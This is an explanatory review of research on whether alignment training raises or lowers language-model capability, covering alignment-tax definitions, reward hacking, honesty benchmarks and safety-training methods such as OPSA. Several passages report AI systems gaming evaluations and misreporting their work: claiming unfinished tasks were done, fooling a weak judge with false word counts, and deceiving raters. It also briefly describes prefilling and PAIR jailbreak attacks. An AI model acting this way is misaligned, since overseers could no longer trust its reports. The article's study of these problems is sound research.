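# Does Making AI Models Safer Also Make Them More Capable? The Evidence on Complementarity and Trade-offs

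## What the claim says and how it can be tested

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, honestly and without causing harm. Capability is how well the system can do tasks such as solving problems, writing code and getting facts right. Researchers disagree about how the two relate in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Some think alignment makes a model more capable. Others think it makes a model less capable, an effect they call an alignment tax. A third view is that the two only appear to rise together because of how researchers measure them, and that this apparent link would disappear if developers trained models harder to raise their scores.

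The optimistic position is called complementarity. In its strict form, it means that an intervention that improves an alignment property also improves capability, or at least does not reduce it, at equal training cost. If this is true, competition leads developers to build safer models, because customers prefer them. Otherwise, either a developer has to accept a weaker product for the sake of safety, or a government has to make every developer do so at once.

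### How developers train a frontier model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. A pretrained model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to help the person typing. All later training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model behaves and reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from September 2026, describes this order. The model was pretrained on web pages, other datasets and text that other models generated, then given post-training meant to produce an assistant with the values Anthropic has written down.

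Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The source of the score varies.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score stands for human approval. Suppose a user wants help declining a wedding invitation. The model drafts two notes, and a paid worker picks the kinder one. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will rate highly. The reward model can then score new drafts without a worker. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, defines RLHF as training against a learned reward model. Its developers used a ready-made reward model instead of hiring people to label answers.

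Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not need a model of human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. If the question is 17 × 24, the model gets a point only if its final answer is 408. If the task is to write a program, it gets the point only if the code passes a set of tests. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of RLVR on a small budget, contrasts the two approaches as a learned judge and a program. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer, intermediate approach, in which a rubric breaks a good answer down into explicit criteria and another language model grades each one. Rubrics can be used for tasks that have no single right answer, but they rely heavily on the grader.

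*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for such training. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If three of eight answers are right, those three become more likely and the other five less likely.

Training cannot be cleanly divided into an alignment stage, RLHF, and a capability stage, RLVR. The verifiable tasks in *Tulu 3* included following precise instructions as well as mathematics. *Rufus-Air* reports that RLHF on one unfiltered set of prompts, a public collection about helpfulness and harmlessness, noticeably damaged the model's coding.

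### What "alignment" covers

"Safer" can refer to many properties. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it trains for, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want a model that supports human oversight, behaves ethically, is honest and is useful. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) worked from a list of fifteen traits in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Five properties matter most to the argument about capability, and there is little reason to expect them all to relate to capability in the same way.

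Of these properties, following the user's intent is the closest to capability. Askell and colleagues describe a user who asks for a word that means "happy" and probably wants several to choose from. A model that gives only one word has misread the request, and most users would call it a worse model. A positive relationship between following intent and capability is therefore nearly true by definition, which makes it poor evidence about the other properties.

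A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. This does not require much knowledge, since a model that answers 40% of questions correctly and reports 40% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Calibration could still help a model work, for instance by identifying which step of a long calculation should be rechecked.

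Refusing harmful requests removes a capability on purpose, at least from the person who asked. The dispute is over how much legitimate work is also lost. Askell and colleagues consider that loss real and hold that the risk of an overcautious model is as real as the risk of a harmful one.

Reward hacking, or gaming tests, means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If a user asks a model to edit some code so that the tests stop failing, and the model finds no general fix, Askell and colleagues want it to tell the user so rather than write code that recognises those tests and forces them to pass. How reducing reward hacking affects measured capability depends on how well the benchmark checks the work. On a coding benchmark with loose checks, a model that stops cheating will score lower, although its code is no worse and its users are better off.

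Honesty is whether a model's statements match what it believes, including whether it admits ignorance. Making a model more honest should not reduce its knowledge, but it can lower its score on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", because a model that abstains gives up the occasional lucky guess. Honesty can also conflict with following instructions. Mythos 5.1 outperforms its predecessor on most capability evaluations, yet Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged that doing so would cause little harm.

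A model's score on one alignment test is a weak guide to its score on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on a large set of alignment tests across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, and found an average rank correlation between tests of only 0.107. That is still more than chance would produce, and a single underlying factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, against at most 20.8% in shuffled data, so the tests do have something in common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports that the model was the company's best-aligned up to then on its automated behavioural audit and was more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often.

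### Honesty and truthfulness

Truthfulness is whether a model's statements are true, while honesty is whether the model believes them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a system that mistakes a plane for a bird. The system is honest but wrong if it reports a bird, and dishonest if it reports a plane, even though that statement is true.

They also write the definitions in logical form. A system is honest if, for every statement S, stating S implies believing S. It is "undeluded" if believing S implies that S is true, and truthful if stating S implies that S is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. This complicates the question of complementarity, because a model can become more truthful just by learning more facts, which is a gain in capability, with no change in its willingness to deceive.

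Evans and colleagues nonetheless preferred truthfulness as a standard for AI, partly because checking it requires no theory of what a machine believes. They also worried about what they called strategic delusion, in which a system trained to be honest but also rewarded for stating some falsehood comes to believe the falsehood, because that is the easiest way to satisfy both demands. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty still has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

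In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offer a workable way to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They ask a model several times, in neutral terms, about a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. If its answers are consistent, they count as its belief. They then give the model a reason to state something else and check whether its statement contradicts that belief. A contradiction counts as a lie, whether or not the belief was correct. They score accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts. The method detects only explicit lies, so a model that misleads by leaving things out passes.

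### Measuring the alignment tax

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, uses "alignment tax" for any extra burden of aligning a system and distinguishes three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline, like the damage to coding ability in *Rufus-Air*. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF version of GPT-3, Leike roughly guessed that this was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment causes. The alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the team could reuse its code and data.

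The argument about complementarity is mostly about the performance tax, which researchers usually express in benchmark points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus its score after safety training. But it is hard to tell how much a loss of, say, three points matters. Leike proposed converting the loss into computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to regain the original score, the tax is T%.

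If the aligned model regains its old score only when it answers every task twice and someone keeps the better answer, it uses twice as much computation, and the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four samples, but only on a tenth of its tasks, it generates three extra samples a tenth of the time, and the tax is 30%. (Leike's figure of 40% for this case also counts the first sample.) When the aligned model needs less computation than the baseline to reach the same score, the tax is negative.

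The measure assumes that the model can still produce good answers and that something can identify them. A program can check the answer to a sum, but choosing the better of two essays requires a judge, which may be wrong. If the model has lost a skill entirely or refuses every time, more sampling won't restore its score.

Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market, because customers can easily switch to a rival model that is as capable but less aligned. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he acknowledged that the products differed in other ways. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that reduce capability only slightly and are easy to add to an existing pipeline. Much larger taxes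 are bearable where no market is involved. If using AI to do the alignment research for a new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget, a 1,000% tax on the research would raise that to 11%.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that safer models are more capable may mean that safety and capability are correlated, that making a model safer makes it more capable, or that the link between the two holds under pressure. The hope that competition will make models safer depends on the second and third claims, but much of the evidence people cite concerns the first.

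The correlation claim is that, across existing models, those with higher capability scores also have higher safety scores. Testing it requires many models from several developers, and safety tests that don't simply measure knowledge. Ren and colleagues compared the training computation of 27 models from five families with their results on MASK, which measures accuracy and honesty separately. Accuracy rose with computation, with a rank correlation of 0.873, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 reversed ones. Honesty tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.599. Anyone who mistook accuracy for honesty would have reported strong complementarity from the same models. Critics call this kind of mistake safetywashing, which means presenting general capability gains as progress on safety. Even a true correlation would not show what causes what, because a developer's newest model tends to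 get both more computation and more alignment work.

To test the intervention claim, researchers have to train the same starting model twice, with and without the alignment method, and compare capability afterwards. The model trained without the method, called a compute-matched baseline, must receive the same amount of training computation as the other, because otherwise any gain might come from additional training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their baseline on an ordinary mix of reinforcement learning data. They trained the other model on the same kind of mix, but replaced 5% of it with conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. This second model matched or beat the baseline on all four capability and instruction-following tests, and it scored 30.5% against 23.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. A comparison with the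 pretrained model, as in the benchmark-points definition of the tax, could not have shown this, because it does not separate the effect of the alignment data from that of the rest of post-training.

Even an intervention that changes only one thing may have different effects in different domains. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) removed the safety data from post-training and measured whether the model's answers stuck to a document it had been given. On safety-related material, removal improved faithfulness to the document by 2.2 percentage points after training on example answers and by 7.5 points after preference training, but on capability-oriented material it made faithfulness slightly worse. A single average would have hidden that the safety data lowered faithfulness in one domain and slightly raised it in the other.

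Survival under pressure is the hardest of the three to establish. It means that the gain persists when developers optimise the score much harder, by training for longer or selecting from more samples. The gain may not persist because every score stands in for something else, as a reward model does for human judgement and a set of tests does for working code. Moderate training tends to improve both the score and what it stands for, while heavy training can exploit the differences between them. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The reward curve alone would have looked like steady progress, but one run on modest hardware cannot show how common such a divergence is.

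Evidence for survival therefore has to come from a series of models trained under increasing pressure, with alignment and capability measured at each stage with tests that the training did not optimise for. The OpenAI experiment compared training without beneficial-trait data to training with a 5% share of it. It did not test a 50% share or a much longer run against the same graders.

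## The view that alignment makes models more capable

### The argument from usefulness

The simplest argument for complementarity, made in the December 2025 essay *Alignment is capability*, is that most tasks depend on what the user intends, so a model that misses the intent is less capable. For example, a model might give only one word for "happy" to a user who wants several.

Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* that RLHF and similar training make a pretrained model worth paying for by narrowing the range of text it produces. Without that training, the model can produce an enormous range of text, most of it useless. Customers are often willing to give up some generality for reliability, and it is rational for them to do so.

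In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike reports that people significantly preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The comparison used prompts from OpenAI's public playground. Leike concludes that the alignment tax was strongly negative on usability, which standard benchmarks capture poorly.

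That comparison is partly circular, because RLHF trains a model to give answers people prefer and the test measured which answers people preferred. Leike also notes that the result leaves out content restrictions, which may add an alignment tax if the model refuses legitimate requests.

The argument also covers only one kind of alignment, following the user's intent. A model that better understands and carries out a user's intent to write malware is more useful to that user and more dangerous to everyone else. Millidge answers that some dangerous capabilities have no buyers. Nobody today would pay extra for an AI that plans billions of years ahead, so preventing a model from planning that far would barely reduce its value. But a reader of *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* on LessWrong, a forum for much of the debate about alignment, replied that better planning is valuable at every range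 from minutes to years. Developers therefore have a reason to keep extending how far ahead models plan, and a limit leaves a model's value intact only at ranges nobody is trying to use.

In a discussion of the essay on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, the commenter godelski argued that RLHF rewards answers that deceive the rater as well as answers that are right, because human raters cannot penalise errors they don't notice. GavCo, who defended the essay, distinguished the ability to deceive from deceptive alignment, in which a model fakes good values during its training, and saw no plausible way for current training to encourage such faking. GavCo also granted that an AI incapable of any deception would be severely limited, since it could not play a bluffing game like *Among Us* or compete in some business situations. On this account, a model may well benefit from being honest with its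 users but would be less capable if it could not deceive at all.

The argument may also be right only for a while. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022) states that "to some degree, safety is a capability" and compares AI to cars. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was central to making them useful. Later measures, such as seat belts, made driving less pleasant, and manufacturers now leave out some life-saving features because they would reduce performance too much. If AI develops the same way, the InstructGPT result belongs to the early period and is weak evidence about models that already follow instructions well.

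### The argument from adoption

A second argument is about what developers will agree to do. The EA Forum's entry *Alignment tax* credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it. In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), Cameron Berg and colleagues at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, propose reducing it below zero, with alignment methods that also make models more capable.

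Berg and colleagues reason that the commercial incentive to build more capable AI is too strong to resist, so a plan that depends on developers giving up capability will probably fail. If a technique made models both safer and more capable, developers would adopt it even if they didn't care about safety. Berg and colleagues therefore argue that alignment researchers should look for such techniques and prefer them to ones that make models safer but leave capability unchanged. In the best case they can imagine, a technique eliminates the risk of human extinction from AI and improves capability so much that nobody can compete without it.

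Berg and colleagues' main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic. The leading developers all adopted it, probably because they needed it to compete. Berg and colleagues also cite Anthropic's early finding that RLHF did not make large models less capable. Another example is process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. They credit it with making OpenAI's o1 better at both reasoning and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. That example is shaky, because OpenAI's public documentation did not say whether o1's training used process supervision. They are most excited about building something like empathy into AI systems, but this was still a proposal.

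Berg and colleagues claim that a good technique improves the whole set of choices, so that a developer can have more performance and more alignment than before. They do not claim that trade-offs disappear, and the developer may still have to choose between a little more of one and a little more of the other.

They also report a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with some probability of advancing capabilities. The respondents had expected their peers to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were. As one commenter objected, these statements are extreme. "Some probability" could be tiny, and "mutually exclusive" means no overlap at all. A researcher could reject both statements and still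 expect alignment to require large trade-offs.

Even if such techniques exist, finding them is not obviously good. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares considers researchers who say that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. He thinks such work usually does more harm than good, because the scarce resource is serial time, the years available for research steps that have to follow one another. A technique that improves both brings powerful AI closer and leaves less time for the alignment problems it doesn't solve. Berg and colleagues respond to a similar worry by saying that developers are pushing ahead anyway. The disagreement depends on whether somebody else would soon have made the same capability gain, in which case the technique improves alignment with little loss of time.

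Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average even if safe transformative AI remained harder to build than the dangerous kind, and Berg and colleagues accepted this. The alignment tax could therefore be negative for today's chatbots but large and positive for the systems people worry about most.

Millidge thinks alignment can spread without a negative tax, because governments can require it and the market leaves room for some extra cost. In 2023 he expected the race between Google and the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI to settle quickly into a slow oligopoly. That has not happened, and Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Fable 5.1 two months later. Developers in a fast race have less room to absorb a cost, which makes the adoption argument more important.

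### Is the gain part of the technique?

The most probing objection to *The case for a negative alignment tax* came from a commenter who doubted that any technique can have a negative tax. An agent might think through the consequences of an action before taking it, and its developer can have it check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only the first, so the ethical check adds a small positive tax every time the agent runs. Thinking ahead serves alignment or capability depending on what the developer uses it for.

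The commenter applied the same reasoning to RLHF. If a developer told raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, the model would probably be no less capable and might be more so, because users see refusals as product failures. On this view, the capability gain from RLHF comes from the helpfulness ratings, and the harmlessness ratings still reduce capability somewhat.

Berg and colleagues replied that some techniques can be used for either alignment or capabilities, while others inherently improve both. They accepted that thinking ahead is dual-use and has no inherent negative alignment tax. But they maintained that RLHF inherently improves both, because the released GPT-4 differed from the pretrained model in far more than refusing some requests.

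This reply doesn't answer the objection. RLHF trains a model towards whatever the raters reward, and the raters can reward helpfulness without harmlessness. GPT-4 improved under the whole package, which doesn't show that each part helped. The damage to coding in *Rufus-Air* also suggests that the effect depends on what goes into the training. The distinction is still useful because researchers can test it. If a technique improves both safety and capability by its nature, removing the part that makes the model safer must also remove the capability gain.

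Another objection in the thread was that money spent on an alignment technique is still a tax, even if the model improves, when the developer knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability. Berg and colleagues replied that an alignment technique might sometimes be the cheapest way to gain a capability. Strict complementarity, meaning complementarity at equal training cost, allows for this possibility.

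### The argument from reliability

The usefulness argument is about single requests, but there is a stronger reason to expect honesty to be beneficial in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools and acting on the results. An agent that truthfully reports its errors and doubts is easier to correct, and other people and agents can build on its work, so users can trust it with longer tasks.

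Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. It will complete a ten-step task correctly about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. If it makes just as many errors but reports half of them, and someone fixes those, its success rate rises to about 95% on the ten-step task and 61% on the hundred-step task. The agent knows nothing more than before, but its honesty about errors improves the results, especially on the longer task.

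Real errors are not independent, although this calculation assumes they are. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that each step builds on the agent's earlier output, so uncertainty from an early step can accumulate through later ones. That makes an early warning more valuable. Similarly, *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) notes that as agents work longer and delegate more, a misreported failure may spread before a human can intervene.

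Unreported errors are a serious problem in practice. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated delegated work in 52 professional domains and found that even frontier models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over long workflows. The errors were sparse but severe, and they compounded silently. Longer documents and longer interactions made the damage worse, and giving the models tools did not help. The experiment doesn't show that a more honest model would have noticed these errors, and a model can only report errors it can detect.

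Reporting doubt can also make an AI less useful. *Overconfident AI* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes an honest AI as one that conveys its uncertainty and points out where more input would help. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also says an agent has to know when to stop and ask, but adds that an agent loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful if it stops at every possible question. The benefit therefore depends on whether the agent is calibrated well enough to ask about the right things.

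Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from real use. It found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also trusted the agent more with experience. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

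These figures are consistent with the reliability argument but don't prove it. Users would also trust more capable models more, and those models would need less help. Anthropic did not compare agents that differed only in honesty, and it doesn't know whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that misaligned behavior made Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 less useful on difficult, long-running projects. The models often skipped the harder parts of a large task and then claimed to have finished. When they cheated and overstated their results, they accomplished less but their work looked better, and it sometimes convinced the AI reviewers checking it. As a result, the user needed a more capable model to get the same amount of useful work. This is one researcher's experience with unusually demanding tasks, but the reliability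 argument predicts this loss.

Models may be able to learn to report such failures even when they don't learn to avoid them. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on training a model to write a separate report on its own answer, and rewarding that report only for honesty. If the model cheated on the task, it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn another by admitting it. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of set lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. During training, the judge became worse at detecting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%. Barak and colleagues argue that this happened because admitting a specific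 failure is easier than hiding it, and checking the admission is easier than checking the whole answer. The confessions did not improve the answers themselves, which would require someone to act on what the model admitted.

It is less clear whether the market will reward this kind of honesty. Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to fix the failures that customers can easily notice and measure, and gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour it describes will be greatly reduced within a year. It is more doubtful about work that even experts find hard to check. The adoption argument is weakest for such work, because customers may not be able to tell an honest report from a flattering one.

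### What the view predicts

If alignment itself makes models more capable, adding alignment training without increasing total computation should not lower scores on unrelated capability tests. OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment has this design. The same should hold for training in restraint. Researchers could test this by training one model on ratings of helpfulness alone and an otherwise identical model on ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. If the view is right, the second model will do at least as well on legitimate tasks, while the critic of RLHF expects it to do slightly worse.

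If the reliability argument is right, honesty should help little on short tests that a model takes alone, and more as tasks get longer and someone can act on the model's reports. If two agents make the same number of errors but one reports them more truthfully, the more honest agent's lead should grow with the number of steps. If it doesn't, that agent is probably reporting the wrong errors or reporting them too late to help.

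The adoption argument holds only if the gain lasts as developers train harder, including on work that customers find difficult to check. If harder training makes a model look more honest to its graders while its unreported errors increase, competition will spread models that only appear aligned.

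## The view that alignment costs capability

### Shared weights

A language model uses the same weights, or parameters, for every task, so training that changes how it answers a request for a bomb recipe also changes how it does algebra, usually by very little. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* likens the loss of capability during safety training to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns a new task. The paper also allows for other causes, such as poor training data or a model that refuses too readily.

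In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out when a single training step does this damage. Each step moves the weights along a gradient, the direction that improves some objective fastest. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning. Adding the safety gradient to a reasoning-only step of size η changes reasoning performance by roughly η⟨g_s, g_r⟩. The inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is positive if the two directions broadly agree and negative if they conflict, so reasoning suffers only when they conflict. When they agree, safety training improves reasoning slightly, although Sun and colleagues' measure of the total tax counts any overall gain as zero. A similar conflict can arise between accuracy and calibrated confidence.

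### Young's geometric theory

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, applies a similar idea to a model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one such direction, v*. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which its score rises fastest, and these directions span the capability subspace, C.

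The alignment tax rate is the squared length of the projection of the safety direction onto that subspace:

τ = ‖P_C v*‖²

The projection is the part of v* that lies within C, like the shadow of a tilted stick on the floor. With a single capability, the rate τ is cos²α, where α is the angle between v* and the capability direction. At 90° the two directions share no component, so the rate is 0. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so the rate is 0.25. At 0° the rate is 1.

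Training can move the representations only so far, because developers usually penalise large departures from the original model. Young calls this limit the budget, B. The largest safety gain ΔS available for a given capability change ΔC is then:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose B is 1 and the angle is 60°. If capability stays constant, safety can rise by 0.87. To get the maximum safety gain of 1, training has to move the representations along v*, which also raises capability by 0.5. The tax is therefore negative, even though the tax rate is 0.25. At 120° the rate is still 0.25, because squaring removes the minus sign, but moving along v* now lowers capability by 0.5.

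The tax rate can never be negative, but the theory permits a negative tax whenever the angle is below 90°. Young derives a result under that name, in which improving a capability also contributes to safety. This is hard to reconcile with Young's description of angles near 0° as the hard case, where making the model safer reduces its capability almost one for one. According to the equation, that happens near 180°, and at 0° safety and capability rise together. The description makes sense only if v* is a direction along which some dangerous capability grows, so that making the model safer means moving backwards along it. The tax rate therefore measures how strongly safety and capability interact, but not whether the interaction helps or hurts.

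Young also asks whether the tax is lower for larger models. Part of the rate comes from packing many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If their directions are random, 40 unrelated capabilities in 4,000 dimensions add about 40/4,000, or 0.01, and doubling the dimensions halves that. The rest does not shrink as models grow, because some tasks need the same skills. For example, persuading readers and manipulating them both require understanding what they believe. Researchers could separate the two parts by measuring the tax on each task across different-sized models from the same family.

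Young reports no experiments, and the theory relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that safety is one direction, or at most a few, that training changes the model too little to move those directions, and that the chosen direction captures what people mean by safety. The theory describes average behaviour, and Young expects safety against deliberate attacks to reduce capability more.

### What refusal training does to reasoning

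Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) provided some early evidence for this view in *The Poison of Alignment*. They trained LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on conversations from a chat app and a public dataset, once with refusals and evasive answers and once without. Removing those answers raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 45.63 to 49.31, and on DROP, a reading test, from 22.61 to 28.10. The paper's headline result is that alignment worsened performance by 4 to 33%, but these are relative differences. The 33% comes from HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, where the model trained with refusals and evasive answers solved 15 and the other solved 20.

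This experiment is now mostly of historical interest. The filter removed about a third of the training data, including some answers to harmless questions, and the team did not measure whether either model was safer. A small model may have learned less because many of its example answers contained no information.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues then trained it to refuse, with five passes through 1,000 harmful requests and example responses. They tried two datasets: DirectRefusal, in which every example has the same short thought followed by a flat refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of thought written by another reasoning model. The table gives average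 accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 new harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Training with SafeChain removed about half the harmful answers and lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

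The results for their other two models look less like a trade-off between capability and safety. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, SafeChain lowered a distilled DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, from 55.56 to 54.55, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because a related model had written the SafeChain examples. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on the same test, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

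The training was also crude. Training on DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight high-end chips, and neither dataset included ordinary reasoning problems to maintain the model's reasoning ability. Five passes over 1,000 examples that all contain the same short thought may teach a model to think briefly about everything.

In the table, reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, so it seems that gains in capability can also reduce safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar effect without any training. They switched on reasoning in Qwen3 models, which doesn't change the weights, so damage to shared weights can't explain the effect. The rate of unsafe final answers rose at all four sizes tested, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, although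 the difference in the largest was not statistically significant. But larger models were mostly safer than smaller ones, so a gain in capability does not always reduce safety.

### Learning from another model's answers

The standard way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers word for word. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this imitation causes much of the safety tax. If another model wrote the examples, the model being trained has to copy an unfamiliar way of reasoning as well as the decision to refuse. Even examples it wrote itself are fixed texts, and training gives every word equal weight.

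To find out which words matter, Fu and colleagues compared a model's word-by-word predictions on 500 harmful prompts with and without a safety instruction. The predictions differed most within the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and much less after about thirty. Words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", accounted for some of the largest differences. A model's first few words largely determine whether it complies, so training it to imitate a refusal of several hundred words mostly uses text that has little to do with compliance.

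Their alternative is on-policy self-distillation, which they call OPSA. The student model answers a prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model, which is also given an instruction to be safe, acts as the teacher. At every token of the student's answer, training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Predictions change little where the two already agree, so training concentrates on the tokens where the safety instruction makes a difference. The student is never given the instruction, so it has to learn to be safe without it.

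The teacher has to be safer than the student for this to work. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. In the three models they checked, instructions that did this more often also produced safer students.

They compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, in which a model imitates fixed safe answers that it wrote earlier. The reasoning score in the table is an average over five tests of mathematics, science and coding. The figure for harmful answers is an average over three tests.

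| Model | Reasoning before | After ThinkSafe | After OPSA | Harmful answers before (%) | After OPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.72 | 44.32 | 47.98 | 65.90 | 15.42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.42 | 67.78 | 72.00 | 49.17 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.04 | 83.31 | 86.58 | 27.33 | 1.92 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.23 | 57.61 | 60.94 | 73.30 | 32.33 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.00 | 71.06 | 71.76 | 54.83 | 8.76 |

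On average, the models lost 3.5 points on reasoning with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA, which also made them safer. Training them to imitate SafeChain's answers lowered their scores by 4.5 points and left them giving far more harmful answers than either method did. Two of the Qwen3 models reasoned better after training than before, which would count as a negative alignment tax.

However, all five models scored lower on both mathematics tests after OPSA than before, by an average of 2.4 points on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and 3.7 on the harder MATH500. Higher coding scores in some models made up for most of this loss in the overall averages. The mathematics results are probably more reliable than the coding results, because Fu and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each mathematics problem but scored only one at each coding problem.

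OPSA did best against prefilling, an attack that fits the diagnosis, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. OPSA reduced the attack's success rate from 37.3% to zero on Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.0% to zero on Qwen3-8B. It was less effective against PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompt in response to the answers, and there it did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in two ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference matters. It uses the student's current answers instead of old ones, and it teaches with full predictions at each token instead of a single example text.

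### Protecting other skills

A second approach keeps ordinary safety training but removes the part of each update that would interfere with other skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this with orthogonal gradient projection. The method estimates the gradients for helpfulness and truthfulness from a few hundred general examples, then subtracts the part of the safety update that lies along them. In Young's terms, the remaining update is at 90° to the protected skills. The method re-estimates the gradients every few steps because they shift as the model changes.

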